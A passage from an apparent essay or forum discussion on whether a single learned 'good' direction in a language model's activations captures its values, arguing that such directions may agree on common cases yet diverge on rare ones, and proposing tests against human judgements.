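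The reply is correct. In the toy network, the good–bad axis was (4, 3), and someone given only those two numbers would learn nothing about sunshine or death. The first commenter largely conceded the point and suggested that the model's idea of goodness lies in the weights that connect this direction to others. Those weights can't take up more space than the whole model, which is about 8 gigabytes for a small one, but the same limit applies to everything else the model knows.

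The first commenter still expects a handful of directions to account for most of the differences in people's judgments of how good various actions are. This could be true, and it would make values easy to read from a trained model even if they take a lot of data to learn. But the directions would still be wrong for a few actions, and these might include the ones we care about most, because unusual plans contribute little to the average.

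The elephant argument also affects what counts as agreement between models. Researchers could use the same 135 pairs to find one clean direction for "good" in each of two models, and steer both models well along it, even though the knowledge behind the directions differed. Both models would put murder at one end and kindness at the other, but they might score painlessly replacing humanity with happier beings differently, since few of their training texts discuss it. Researchers could test for this by comparing the two models' scores on many such cases, and by comparing both with human judgements where people have settled ones.
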